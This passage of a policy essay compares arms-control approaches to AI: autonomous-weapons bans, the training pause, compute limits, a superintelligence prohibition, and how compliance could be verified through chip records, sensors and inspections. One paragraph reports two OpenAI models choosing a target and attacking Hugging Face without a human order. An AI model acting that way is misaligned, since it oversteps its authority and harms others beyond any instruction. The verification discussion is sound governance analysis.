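The campaigners of 2015 wanted to restrict a function, by banning offensive weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The Phalanx, a gun usually mounted on a warship, is a borderline case. It selects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles on its own because people would react too slowly, but few campaigners wanted to ban it.

Opponents of autonomous weapons had different reasons for excluding systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. The 2015 signatories could call it defensive. Russell excludes antimissile systems because they are not lethal. The political scientist Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping Killer Robots*, calls the Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous because it repeats programmed actions within tight limits in a fairly controlled setting. These reasons lead to different conclusions if the gun fires at an aircraft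 with a pilot inside. Russell's reason no longer applies because the gun is now lethal, but the other two still do because it is defending the ship and following its program.

In November 2026 the Red Cross urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

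The pause letter's signatories wanted to restrict the training of AI systems, whatever anyone planned to use them for. They set the limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not explain in the letter how to measure power. Suppose a company with better methods uses half as much computing as GPT-4 needed to train a model that beats GPT-4 on every test. The company has complied with the pause if power means computing, but has broken it if power means ability. In the second case, the company could not be sure it had broken the pause until it had trained and tested the model.

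*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts a limit on the computing used in pre-training, the main stage of training, as a substitute for judging danger directly. Researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge danger reliably, whereas a company can calculate in advance whether it will exceed a computing limit. But as methods improve, a fixed limit lets companies build more capable systems each year, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

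FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence defines its proposed prohibition by the outcome people fear, so an efficient company could not avoid it by using less computing. But an AI system that was far better than any person at mathematics, programming and AI research and mediocre at everything else would not be a superintelligence by the usual definition, which requires far exceeding people across most intellectual tasks. Such a system might still be able to design a superintelligence in a short time. The prohibition would therefore allow developers to build the most dangerous step towards superintelligence.

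The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. The Trump administration now requires the US government to call AI in general "super intelligence", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). A treaty would need its own definition, because if officials read FLI's demand in that sense, it would prohibit even simple programs, such as one that answers questions about lost parcels.

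A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. They chose a target and attacked it without a human order, but nobody had built them as weapons and they killed no one. A pause would have prevented their training if it had still been in force, because both were much more capable than GPT-4. A prohibition on superintelligence would have allowed them, since neither was a superintelligence.

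"Pacing the Frontier" focuses on yet another target, the speed at which AI automates its own development. This suits its signatories' fear of recursive self-improvement better than a limit on any single model would. But it proposes no speed limit, and a government that wanted one would first have to decide what to measure.

### Who must comply

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to bind states, and dozens of them can build drones. The signatories of the pause letter appealed first to a few AI companies and then to governments. The companies did not pause, and in 2026 many of their employees appealed to the US government.

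One reason may be competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentioned antitrust problems, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. A government can give them permission or impose the same rule on all of them. The state legislators behind three American AI safety laws were unwilling to wait for that, and in a September 2026 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to work together on slowing down.

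An American rule would not bind China. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, and that other countries would follow. This would avoid the consensus rule that has held up the weapons talks in Geneva, but the two governments have made little progress. In September 2026 they discussed an emergency mechanism to tell each other about serious AI incidents. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was still not operating in mid-November, when American officials also hoped to discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems.

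### Inspecting weapon software and tracking computing clusters

Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant because it needs long rows of centrifuges, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The difference is mostly in the software and may be only a setting, according to an article in Lawfare.

Russell suggested in 2015 that inspectors could examine that software. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control, writes in another Lawfare article that armed forces would find such an inspection much too intrusive, and that even after a clean inspection, the army could quickly upload a different version. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

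Altmann and Mark Gubrud therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a person had been in control, which would require records that the army could not alter. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and store such weapons, together with ordinary intelligence work, and concludes that no country would find cheating worth the risk. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), to which Altmann belongs, accepts that an army might add autonomy by installing new software, but expects militarily powerful systems to need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide.

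This argument is more convincing for large weapons than for small ones. An army cannot easily conceal trials of an autonomous fighter aircraft, but it could test a small drone in a warehouse. Checking records after an attack also cannot save the people it killed, and a terrorist group would keep no records for an inspector.

Training a leading AI system leaves much clearer physical traces because it takes a lot of computing. The total number of calculations is the number of chips times the calculations each performs per second times the number of seconds. Suppose a treaty set a limit of 10²⁵ calculations, and each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while a hidden cluster of 100 would need about eight years. Cheating at a useful speed would require a large building full of expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

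Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not had formal peer review, examine how governments could check agreements on computing at this scale. By large-scale use they mean thousands of chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country was using its known data centres as it claimed, and also that it had no hidden ones and no large collection of chips scattered across many places. Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check:

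- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three need little new technology, and governments could begin with them, but they may fail if conspirators are loyal or lie well. The other three could provide stronger evidence, but some of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to evade them until engineers make substantial progress. A government might also refuse an inspection, though the refusal could count as a violation.

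Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a less hopeful assessment. Under a treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts from both sides could check the reading, but no such instrument can detect that an AI system will do harm.

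The two views are compatible because they concern different measurements. An inspector may be able to establish how much computing went into a model without learning whether it is dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to show that a technical limit serves its purpose. A treaty limiting computing would be the easiest to check, but it could miss an efficient and dangerous system. Banning superintelligence would address the right danger, but inspectors would have no agreed way to recognise it in time.

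Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They write that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Inspectors can also learn the most from large clusters while a company is training a model. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. If someone steals or publishes the file, inspectors will struggle to find forbidden software on ordinary machines, much as they would with drones.
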